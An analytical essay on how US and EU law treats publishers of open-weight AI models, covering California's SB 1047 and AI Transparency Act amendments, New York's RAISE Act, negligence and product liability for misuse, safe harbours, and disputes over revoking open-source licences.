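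The three organisations objected most strongly to having to certify outcomes that depend on other people. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note, and that controlling what users do with general-purpose tools would seriously harm rights such as privacy. The word processor comparison makes the bill look broader than it was. A kidnapper can write the note by hand, so the software adds almost nothing to the crime, whereas the bill dealt only with models that materially enabled harm on a huge scale. *Understanding AI* made a better comparison with trucks, which do help people build large bombs, though no manufacturer could certify that none of its trucks would be used that way. The bill also did not require developers to monitor their users, although a company might have chosen to do so as a safeguard, which a publisher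 of weights could not do.

They also asked Wiener to reconsider requiring developers to identify in advance which tests and results would provide reasonable assurance, especially for derivatives. They got much of what they wanted in the August amendments, which let developers settle the specific tests before release instead of before training, and replaced certification under penalty of perjury with a statement of compliance. The tests still had to cover derivatives.

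The signatories also asked for a broader definition of an open-source model. The bill defined it as one that anyone may freely obtain, modify and redistribute, and they wanted to include models with legal or technical limits on use. They suggested working with a body such as the Open Source Initiative, an odd choice because its own definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. The change would have had little effect on release duties, because in the bill as introduced the term mattered only for an advisory committee on open-source AI, and the final text does not define it.

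The letter's most far-reaching request was to divide duties among everyone involved, according to what each could technically do and how their part affected end users. It did not propose a specific division, and Wiener did not adopt the request. His $10 million floor exempted small modifiers, which protected the communities that fine-tune models but left the original developer solely responsible for what they produced. Open-source organisations want freedom for both publishers and modifiers, but a law that gave both full freedom would require nobody to check a dangerous derivative before its release. Dividing the duties would place some of them on volunteers.

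### Mozilla's appeal, the AI Alliance and the veto

Mozilla remained opposed after the bill passed. Its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but asked Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open source, and to pursue alternatives that addressed concrete risks. Mozilla feared that the bill would concentrate AI further in a few large companies and make it less safe. It singled out only the provision on updating the thresholds. It did not repeat its August complaints about assurance and certification, perhaps because the amendments had partly met them. In the post introducing the August letter, Mozilla (2024) had described the harms the bill addressed as "critical, and as of now theoretical", which helps explain why it thought the known benefits of open models outweighed them.

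The AI Alliance had opposed an earlier version. In the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, it pointed out that no open model had yet reached 10^26 operations. Meta's largest Llama model that summer had used 3.8 × 10^25. But open models were growing, and the Alliance thought that the bill would freeze them at the level of 2024. It would have preferred to regulate risky applications of AI and leave model development alone. If the legislature insisted on regulating developers, the Alliance wanted three changes:

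- an exemption for safe models that open developers could realistically obtain;
- duties only where the developer had control;
- specific exceptions for responsible open-source releases.

The committee removed the exemption instead of making it easier to obtain. Lawmakers limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the release ban still covered what others might do with copies outside that control. They never added a general exception for open source. An exception would have defeated the ban's purpose by letting a company publish the weights of the models that were hardest to control.

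Wiener tried to reassure these critics. "My goal is not to shut down open source," he told an audience at the startup investor Y Combinator in July, as Understanding AI reported. He had also written in an open letter that open sourcing had long driven innovation and security in software. His amendments addressed the criticism more substantially by protecting small modifiers, excluding harms to which the developer's model had not materially contributed, and changing the standard from assurance to care. He kept the principle that developers should consider what others could turn a model into before publishing it.

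In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His reasoning was closer to the AI Alliance's case for regulating applications than to the three organisations' complaint about vague standards. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relies on disclosure and has no release ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the release ban in New York's bill first among the differences between the two.

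### New York's ban on risky deployment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. In the version the state Senate approved, before deploying a frontier model, which included posting its weights, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, record its tests and adopt appropriate safeguards. It could not deploy the model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

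The act was narrower than SB 1047. It had no separate category of derivatives, although the developer had to test whether others could modify the model in a way that increased the risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The attack on the power grid described above would not have qualified even if it had caused $1 billion of damage, because a person directed it.

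If someone used the model to build a weapon, the act would have held the developer responsible only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means, such as a different design or better security. The second condition would have helped publishers of weights, who could have argued that mass murder by one of a great many users was possible but not probable. The third was less certain to help them, since a prosecutor might have argued that keeping the weights secret was itself a reasonable security measure.

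The Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, labelled the ban "strict liability", a term for responsibility without fault. The label is only partly right, because although the ban applied regardless of how careful the developer had been, the risk had to be unreasonable and the three conditions limited which harms counted.

Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance warned legislative leaders that the bill would probably be "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models". It mainly argued that the original developer of an open model cannot prevent misuse, because those who deploy the model and build applications with it decide how to use it, and that the developer should not have to predict an indefinite range of uses. The Alliance also called the foreseeability and prevention standards untested, and expected providers to prohibit New York companies from using their open models.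 Its campaign page, *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, described "unreasonable risk" as a subjective standard that would expose developers to liability for other people's actions.

The argument about control holds for what happens after release, but the developer controls the decision to release, and the ban applied to that decision. The developer also had to foresee only the uses that could lead to the listed catastrophes. The charge is therefore even less accurate for New York's ban than for the final SB 1047. The Alliance had a stronger case on uncertainty, because no court had decided when publishing weights creates an unreasonable risk, and a first violation could cost $10 million. A licence that excluded New York companies might not have helped a worried developer, because the act covered any frontier model operating even partly in the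 state, and a licence cannot prevent copies from being used there.

In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from October 2025, Assembly Member Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, answered its opponents by arguing that companies have strong incentives to take shortcuts on their safety plans, and that government should set "a basic floor of safety" for all of them. He said he had sent the leading AI companies drafts well before introducing the bill, and that some of its loudest opponents had declined to propose changes. *Transformer* presented the ban as a way to make companies act on their own test results. These are reasonable arguments for a floor, but they leave unclear how a publisher of weights could know it had met one. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told *Transformer* that much would depend on how the Attorney General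 interpreted "reasonable".

### What the 2026 amendment removed

Governor Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Open-source groups had made a similar complaint, but so had much of the industry. Hochul's stated aim was to align the law with California's, which does not show that open source was the deciding concern.

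The resulting amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. It dropped the ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk, the separate duty to adopt appropriate safeguards, and the rule on harm caused by another person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendment also removed the "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" limits, which broadens the definition of the risks that developers must consider. The broader definition matters less for open developers than it would have under the old act, because the new one requires large developers to assess and disclose those risks but sets no level of risk at which they must withhold a model.

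The law now lets each large developer set that level. The developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and it must follow that framework. If it promises to withhold the weights of any model above a certain level of risk but publishes them, it faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Without such a promise, it may publish the weights if it meets its other duties. Developers below the revenue threshold do not need a framework.

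## Liability for what others do with a model

Neither California nor New York now prohibits developers from publishing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. But if someone uses the model to injure another person, the victim may still be able to sue the developer. Tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful injuries, applies even without an AI statute, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no US law shields software from it.

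### Compensation and fines

A fine for breaking a safety statute goes to the government, not to victims. California and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework even if nobody gets hurt. A victim who sues has to prove an injury, but not that the developer broke an AI law or trained its model with more than 10^26 operations. EleutherAI's Pythia models are far below every threshold in the frontier laws, but their makers could still face a negligence claim.

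Safety statutes can make such claims easier to win. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would treat such a product as defective outright, while a developer's compliance with safety rules would count only as evidence in its favour. If an open project is exempt from a safety requirement, victims therefore can't use a breach of that requirement to establish a defect, but they can still prove their case in the ordinary way.

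### A negligence claim against a publisher of weights

Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The person suing must show that the defendant had a duty to act with reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused an actual injury, according to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

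Suppose again that a stranger spends $50,000 removing a published model's refusals and then attacks a power grid. A patient on a ventilator dies in the blackout, and the family sues the company that published the weights.

The company probably owed the patient a duty of care, because negligence law covers all activities that pose foreseeable risks of injury to others. But judges make exceptions for ordinary commerce. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly. A factory whose only loss in the blackout was a week's production would probably recover nothing, since negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Negligence law could therefore provide no compensation for much of the damage that frontier laws count towards a catastrophe.

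To decide whether the company breached its duty, a court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done. One well-known test, which scholars dispute, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of that loss. Say the attack does $600 million of damage, and $300,000 of testing by hired hackers would have made it less likely by 0.1 percentage points. P × L is then $600,000, so the company was negligent to skip the tests. Keeping the weights secret might have reduced the probability by a full percentage point, which is worth $6 million. If open release brings the public $50 million of benefits, the company could reasonably publish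 anyway. It could not if secrecy would have reduced the probability by ten points, worth $60 million.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and juries don't decide cases with a formula. The example still shows two ways the negligence test helps open developers. If the attacker could have done the same with another model, P is close to zero, so the relevant risk is the marginal risk. The test also counts benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence to strict liability.

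The company could also point to common practice. Under a rule from the English case *Bolam*, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. Many labs publish weights, which would help its defence. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also reports that adversarial testing and outside audits are becoming standard in the industry, and a volunteer project that cannot afford them may look careless.

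Causation would be the hardest thing for the family to prove. They would have to show that the stranger used this model and that it made a difference, but a publisher of weights has no record of what people do with their copies. In *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024), writing as head of public policy at Stability AI, compared tracing a model's output to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The lack of records protects users' privacy and also helps the developer's defence in court.

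The company would then argue that the stranger's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. A developer could make the same argument about a user who tricks a closed model into ignoring its safeguards. The argument often fails under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that, under the *Restatement*, another person's act does not relieve the defendant of liability if it falls within the scope of the risk the defendant created. If publishing the weights was careless because criminals could retrain the model for hacking, the company could not escape liability by blaming a criminal who did so.

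The law is less settled on how precisely the company had to foresee the attack. Some scholars think it enough that a developer could foresee the general type of failure. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but objects that it gives courts no method for dividing fault among several parties, which here might be the company, the stranger and whoever supplied the hacking data. Without such a method, the paper warns, victims may get nothing or developers may face liability they cannot predict. Courts have had little chance to develop one for open models. The recent suits that Ramakrishnan lists mainly concern chatbots that companies such as Character.AI and OpenAI run themselves.

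### Product liability and licence disclaimers

Under strict product liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took every possible precaution. But no US state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and Ramakrishnan expects many open releases to fall outside product liability because they involve no commercial sale or distribution. The family would also need to identify a defect, and a model that competently writes code for a criminal is arguably working as intended.

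Ramakrishnan also opposes a general rule of strict liability for misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under such a rule, the developer would be liable simply for having released a model that teaches well. Developers of general-purpose models would also find it hard to get insurance, because the range of possible misuse is so wide. Courts have had similar doubts about insurance when asked to hold makers of non-defective components liable for other companies' defective products.

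Most open-source licences include a disclaimer of warranty and liability. CCIA (2025), a trade association for communications and technology companies, objected to a clause in the RAISE bill that would have stopped developers from shifting liability to users as a condition of use. It wrote that open developers have no individual contracts with their users and "cannot function" without such disclaimers. It traced the practice back to at least the first GNU General Public License, an early free-software licence.

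A disclaimer can bind only people who accept the licence. A startup that builds a product on the model has accepted the terms, so it may have no claim if the model fails and it loses customers. The patient on the ventilator never saw the licence, so the disclaimer is no defence against a claim by the family. A licence could also require users to reimburse the developer for any claims, but a criminal would ignore that, and an honest user could pay no more than they own. Disclaimers therefore never protected developers from claims by bystanders, but CCIA was right that voiding them would expose open developers to claims by their own users.

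For some claims, the disclaimer may not bind users either. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* quotes the Supreme Court of California in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), which held that a company's contractual limits on its liability were "immaterial" to strict liability in tort.

### The argument from knowledge and control

Open-source advocates argue that people should be responsible for harm to the extent that they know about it and can control it. A developer who has published a model's weights, they say, does not know what users are doing with it and cannot stop them, so liability should rest with those who deploy or misuse the model.

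Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that "obligations should reflect an actor's actual knowledge and control", but he does not think open projects should be exempt from regulation. His main example is a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to ask users' ages and pass an age range on to apps. This suited Apple and Microsoft, but many versions of Linux come from volunteers and have no central user accounts. After open-source organisations and developers protested, legislators revised the rules to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

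In their 2024 letter on SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face wanted lawmakers to consider the abilities of developers and deployers "to either cause or mitigate harms". This principle is broader than Slater's, because a developer who can do nothing after release may still have helped cause the harm by creating a dangerous capability and giving it away. Their word-processor comparison omits this contribution, since a word processor adds almost nothing to the crime of someone who types a ransom note on it.

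The word "actual" in Slater's version would make developers responsible only for dangers they knew about, so those who did no testing would be safest from liability. Negligence law avoids this by also covering dangers the developer should have known about. Even so, Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, since the results may become evidence against them. A rule based on actual knowledge alone would discourage them more.

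The second step is true only after release. Before then, the developer can test the model, delay it, offer it through an API or give the weights only to selected researchers. Ramakrishnan thinks that publishing a model irreversibly gives the world all of its capabilities, including those that someone could bring out by malicious fine-tuning. He understands that some people in the industry believe developers should never be liable for enabling misuse, and he considers that position indefensible.

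Developers cannot learn everything a model can do by testing it. Ramakrishnan concedes that a little fine-tuning, or extra software around a model, can make it much more capable, and that people may discover the most effective methods only after release. This could be a reason to blame open developers less for such surprises, or to expect more care from them before release because they cannot correct mistakes afterwards. Both arguments fit within negligence law, under which developers are not at fault for dangers that reasonable tests would have missed, but more testing is reasonable because release is permanent.

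The argument for holding others liable is strongest when someone careless but identifiable changes the model. CCIA compares this person to a mechanic who modifies a car engine so badly that it explodes, for which nobody would blame the engine's maker. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example, in which a university receives a model's weights and negligently fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the original developer should not be liable unless it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. The university is also a known institution that can pay damages.

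*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) considered a scenario in which a terrorist starts a pandemic with help from a retrained open model. The paper expected the law to place liability on the unknown person who had retrained and shared the model, not on the original developer. It considered this unreasonable once it was clear that people could easily retrain even very large models in dangerous ways. In Slater's age-check example, Apple and Microsoft can still do the checking, but no company is in a position to check what a criminal does with a retrained model at home.

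Compensating victims is a weaker reason to sue a nonprofit. EleutherAI could not pay for the damage from a blackout, let alone a pandemic. A judgment against it would close the institute and leave most of the victims with nothing. Large companies that publish weights can pay much more, but being able to pay does not mean they were careless. If compensation is the main aim, compulsory insurance or a public fund would achieve it more reliably than looking for a defendant with money.

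Some of the sympathy for open developers rests on their generosity, which counts for little in tort law. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), the legal scholar Bryan Choi traces the special treatment of open source to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that protected charities from lawsuits. He thinks people who donate models should still take due care, however much the public benefits. Those benefits can still affect what counts as due care, as in the calculation above.

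### Free and commercial software in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". This exclusion protects most nonprofit projects, but it depends on whether the activity is commercial rather than on the developer's knowledge or control.

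Under the recitals of the EU directive, which explain its purpose, posting open-source software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market unless it is done in the course of a commercial activity. Supply by nonprofits is in principle not commercial. It becomes commercial if they charge for the software, or if they require personal data and use it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. EleutherAI could therefore publish another model like Pythia without liability under the directive. If it sold access to the same model through an API, the directive would probably cover that service.

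Companies cannot rely on the exclusion merely because they charge nothing. The directive covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a cloud company that gives away weights to attract customers may well be liable, even though it has no more control over the published copies than a nonprofit does. The EU says the exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research, which explains this difference in treatment better than control does.

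The exclusion is less clear for AI models than for ordinary programs. The recitals describe free software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. An open-weight model may not qualify if its training code is withheld or its licence forbids certain uses. The text also does not settle whether weights alone are software or information, which is not a product. These doubts matter more to companies than to nonprofits. They should matter little to nonprofits because a manufacturer that never placed its product on the market has a separate defence, and placing on the market requires a commercial activity. heise online's *Software providers beware* reports that the scope of the exclusion is still under discussion.

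When a company builds a nonprofit's free model into a commercial product, the company, not the nonprofit, is liable for defects in the model. This is close to what the open-source organisations want. If the model came from a commercial publisher, the victim can seek full compensation from either company. A company that uses a small software maker's component may agree not to recover the cost from that maker, but no agreement can limit what the victim can claim.

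Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then puts it on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer. But control includes modifications that the original manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model. A victim could therefore argue that a company that published weights commercially under such a licence remains responsible for defects that others introduced. The company would answer that general permission is not consent to a particular change. It could cite a recital under which merely failing to prohibit added components is not consent, though the recital does not address licences that expressly permit changes.

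The directive would do little for victims of the power-grid attack. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but does not cover businesses' losses. A criminal's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, but the victim must first show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as a moment's inattention or the behaviour of children. Retraining a model to attack a power station goes well beyond those examples. The directive is much better suited to a case in which a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. If nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through a special scheme.

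The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity. As Slater notes, it adds a lighter set of duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations (typically foundations) that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with the authorities, who cannot fine them for violations. Open-source foundations had objected to the first draft, which had no such category. The duties are meant to prevent harm, and having a policy would not settle a victim's claim for compensation. Still, the Act recognises organisations that maintain a project without selling it as a separate category, which California's and New York's frontier laws do not.

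### The AI LEAD Act and a federal duty of care

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. Its findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. The sponsors' announcement, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, quotes the American Association for Justice and the Social Media Victims Law Center in support. The bill is not limited to frontier models and would apply to open projects of any size.

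The bill has no exemption for open source, nonprofits or free distribution. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for their own or another's use. This can include an unincorporated group of volunteers. Victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the system. They could also sue without proving fault if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Unlike the EU directive, the bill would cover financial and reputational harm.

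To prove careless design, a victim would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The victim's lawyer might argue that the developer could have offered the model through an API instead of publishing the weights. The bill does not settle whether the way a model is released is part of its design, and that question could decide many cases brought against open developers.

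The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. An open licence authorises modification in advance, and every developer now anticipates that someone will strip out a model's refusals. Publishers of weights would therefore rarely be able to use this defence. A licence that banned dangerous changes might help a little, but the model would no longer count as open source.

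If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could sue the deployer instead, and the deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. Victims would therefore have someone to seek compensation from, at least where a business ran the model. Businesses would also have a reason to avoid models from small nonprofits and anonymous teams, since they might have to pay for harm those developers caused. Foreign developers, such as LAION in Germany, would have to appoint a permanent US resident as their agent before making a system available in the country.

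The bill would also apply to harm and conduct from before it became law, so victims could sue over weights that a project published years ago. Its ban on unreasonable liability limits in terms and conditions would weaken the usual open-source disclaimers. It is unclear whether any open-source nonprofits have responded to the bill.

Senate negotiators were working on a narrower proposal in September 2026. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block some releases. The senators had published no text, which left open the two questions that matter most to open developers: whether victims could sue for a breach of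 the duty, and whether a developer's design would have to account for what others might do to published weights. No nonprofit's view of the duty of care is known.

Ramakrishnan notes that another federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to "users". Read literally, this duty would not cover the patient on the ventilator, because the patient never used the model.

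### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would protect developers from some claims if they met conditions set in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes it as immunity from liability in return for measures such as independent audits and disclosure. This could give developers less reason to avoid looking for dangers, because one who found and reported a danger would be safer in court than one who had not looked.

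In a comment to a federal agency studying published weights, the US nonprofit Public Knowledge (2024) proposed a safe harbour specifically for open models, based on certification and testing. A small project would find it much easier to work with a known list of tests than with a jury's later opinion of what was reasonable. But if certification required an expensive audit, large companies would get immunity while volunteers remained exposed to liability.

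Choi (2025) explains in *Tainted Source Code* that judges traditionally gave food donors no special protection, and that legislatures later created limited safe harbours for them. He would apply similar principles to donated code. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, wants the same standards for open and closed models, with a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research. This safe harbour would help EleutherAI more than Meta or Alibaba, and leave the most capable open models subject to ordinary claims.

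The term can also mean protection from antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed this for AI labs in October 2026, so that they could cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would encourage more open releases but would not protect their publishers from claims by injured people.

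A safe harbour for published weights has to deal with dangers that are discovered later. A model might pass every required test in January, and in June someone might find a cheap way to turn it into a hacking tool. The safe harbour would still protect a developer who had met every requirement, while copies of the model stayed in circulation. Unless lawmakers added insurance or a compensation fund, the people injured after June would bear their own losses.

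## Control after release: shutdown duties and licence revocation

A court can make a developer pay for harm that a published model has caused, but copies of the model keep running. Some lawmakers have therefore tried to make developers shut down those copies or withdraw permission to use them. California's legislature put a shutdown duty into SB 1047 and a revocation duty into a separate law on marking AI-generated images, video and audio.

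### SB 1047's "full shutdown"

Under the first version of SB 1047, a developer that did not qualify for the bill's exemption had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it started training a model. The bill defined this as stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, on all computers in a person's custody, control or possession. It did not specify whether "a person" meant only the developer, so a company that had published its weights might have to be able to switch off just its own machines or also a copy on a stranger's laptop. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on an early draft, described the duty as having a shutdown capability during training, when the developer normally still holds every copy.

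No developer could meet the broadest reading of the shutdown duty. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot send it a stop command. A developer could build an off switch into its own program for running the model, but users can run the weights with a different program. Brooks pointed out that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in one month. Some of them surely downloaded it more than once, but the shutdown would be incomplete if even one copy kept running.

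Legislators later narrowed the definition to training and to the models and derivatives the developer controlled. Brooks, writing a week before the session ended, attributed the problem to earlier drafts. The narrower duty was easy for an open project to meet, and it did not cover published copies. The bill dealt with those only through its ban on dangerous releases, which applied before publication.

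The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the "kill switch" among SB 1047's most controversial provisions, and reports that critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. That criticism was fair if the duty covered copies run by other people, but any company can shut down its own servers. SB 53 dropped the duty.

### A licence the developer must take back

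California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, tried to control published models through their licences. It is not a frontier law, because it has no computation threshold and concerns deepfakes rather than catastrophes.

The act took effect on August 2, 2026, and at first covered only providers whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users. They had to embed in the images, video and audio their systems produced an invisible, machine-readable mark giving the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier.

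Someone with a copy of an AI system can remove the step that marks its output, so the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also regulated licences. A provider had to require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the mark. If the provider knew that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that government lawyers could ask a court to stop a licensee who kept using the system, and that a provider in breach owed $5,000 for each day.

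A company that sells access to business customers can comply with a shutdown duty fairly easily, because it knows who they are and can close their accounts. An open project usually has no customer list or accounts to close, so it can only withdraw legal permission to use the model.

In 2026 Senator Josh Becker, who had written the act, introduced SB 1000 to amend it. The bill removed the million-user threshold. According to a Senate analysis on the bill's page at CalMatters (2026), this was meant to make the marking duties "also fall on those who download and modify open-source systems". But it also extended the revocation duty to any volunteer who published an image generator that Californians could use. Becker rewrote the licence clause several times before the bill passed.

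| Version | What the licence had to require | What the provider had to do about a licensee who broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | Keep the marking function | Revoke the licence within 96 hours |
| SB 1000, spring 2026 | Include the marking data where feasible | Revoke the licence within 48 hours |
| SB 1000, June 2026 | Keep the system compliant where feasible, and let the provider end permission if it is not | Terminate permission within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable |
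| SB 1000 as signed, September 2026 | Nothing, but the provider must notify licensees of their duties | Terminate permission or send a notice within 72 hours |

### Why open-source licences are irrevocable

Slater calls the permission in an open-source licence durable because the original developer generally cannot withdraw it from people who have already built on the work. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), people keep their permission as long as they follow its conditions, such as sharing the source code of what they distribute.

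Suppose a research group publishes an image generator under an open licence. A hobbyist retrains it to draw anatomical diagrams and removes the marking step. A small company builds the hobbyist's version into a teaching program, puts the marking back, and sells it to 300 schools. Under the June draft of SB 1000, the research group would have had 72 hours to revoke the hobbyist's licence after learning what the hobbyist had done. The hobbyist would then have had to stop using and sharing the model, including the modified version.

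The company would probably have kept its own permission, since under the usual open licences that permission comes directly from the original developers. But it could no longer have got corrections from the hobbyist, and its lawyers would have had to work out whether it could still rely on a version whose maker had lost the right to distribute it. They would have had the same worry about every other model the company used. An open model may contain the work of dozens of people the company has never dealt with, which makes it harder to check than a single supplier's contract.

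### The coalition's letter and a nonprofit's reply

In June 2026 four companies asked the legislature to change the licence clause: GitHub, Hugging Face, the image-generator developer Black Forest Labs, and the Mozilla Corporation, which is owned by the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation. Tucker (2026) summarised their letter for GitHub in *Advocating for fixes to California AI Transparency Act to protect open source*. The companies argued that mandatory revocation was incompatible with widely used open-source licences and would create uncertainty for everyone who builds on shared code. They proposed following the EU's code of practice on transparency. GitHub says that code only requires developers of open models to use their documentation to tell downstream users about good practice.

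The coalition also called revocation unnecessary, arguing that the law already directly covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. For small developers, this was true only under SB 1000, which removed the user threshold. Under the act as it stood, someone who stripped the marking from a model and offered the model to 50,000 users a month had no marking duty as a provider.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, took the opposite side. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, accused the companies of using open source as a pretext for avoiding work that would benefit their users. He argued that no widely used generative AI system was close to being free software, so the licence conflict was moot. He also argued that existing licences could accommodate the June draft. Permissive licences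 such as MIT let redistributors add their own terms. The GPL already terminates the rights of people who violate it, and under it anyone who cannot distribute a work while meeting both the licence and another legal obligation "may not convey it at all".

Kühn's first argument is right about the best-known chatbots but too sweeping for image generators, since Black Forest Labs itself has released the weights of one under Apache 2.0. Such a release may not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, but the licence conflict is the same.

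His second argument shows that a developer could obey the law, but not that the model would still be open source afterwards. A commenter replying to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) on social media described the dilemma well. Under the 2024 act, a developer who revoked an ordinary open licence would itself be in breach, because the licence allowed the user to make the change. Under the June draft, the licence would have had to restrict modifications, so it would no longer have met the standard definition of open source. The GPL clause that Kühn cites resolves the conflict by stopping distribution, which is what the coalition feared. When the GPL terminates a violator's rights, people who received copies from the violator keep their own rights if they follow the licence.

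### What the final text changed

Becker amended the bill on August 21, 2026, two months after the letter. Both houses then passed it with no votes against, and the governor signed it on September 30, with immediate effect. Providers no longer have to put any terms in their licences, but when they license a system, they must notify the licensee of the duties the act imposes. An open project could presumably do this in a file published with the weights.

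If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to terminate the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report which it did. If no report arrives, or the licensee reports doing neither, the provider must inform the Attorney General. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes this as replacing revocation with notice, remediation and reporting, although providers may still choose to terminate.

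The amendment resolves the licence conflict because the order to stop now comes from the state. The research group can send a notice and leave the hobbyist's licence in place, and the hobbyist must comply with the act as with any other law. The coalition didn't get everything it wanted, since a developer that learns of a violation must still pass on the notice and may have to report its own users. The coalition may also not deserve all the credit for the amendment. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the technology trade group TechNet had also complained that the bill left model developers to police others.

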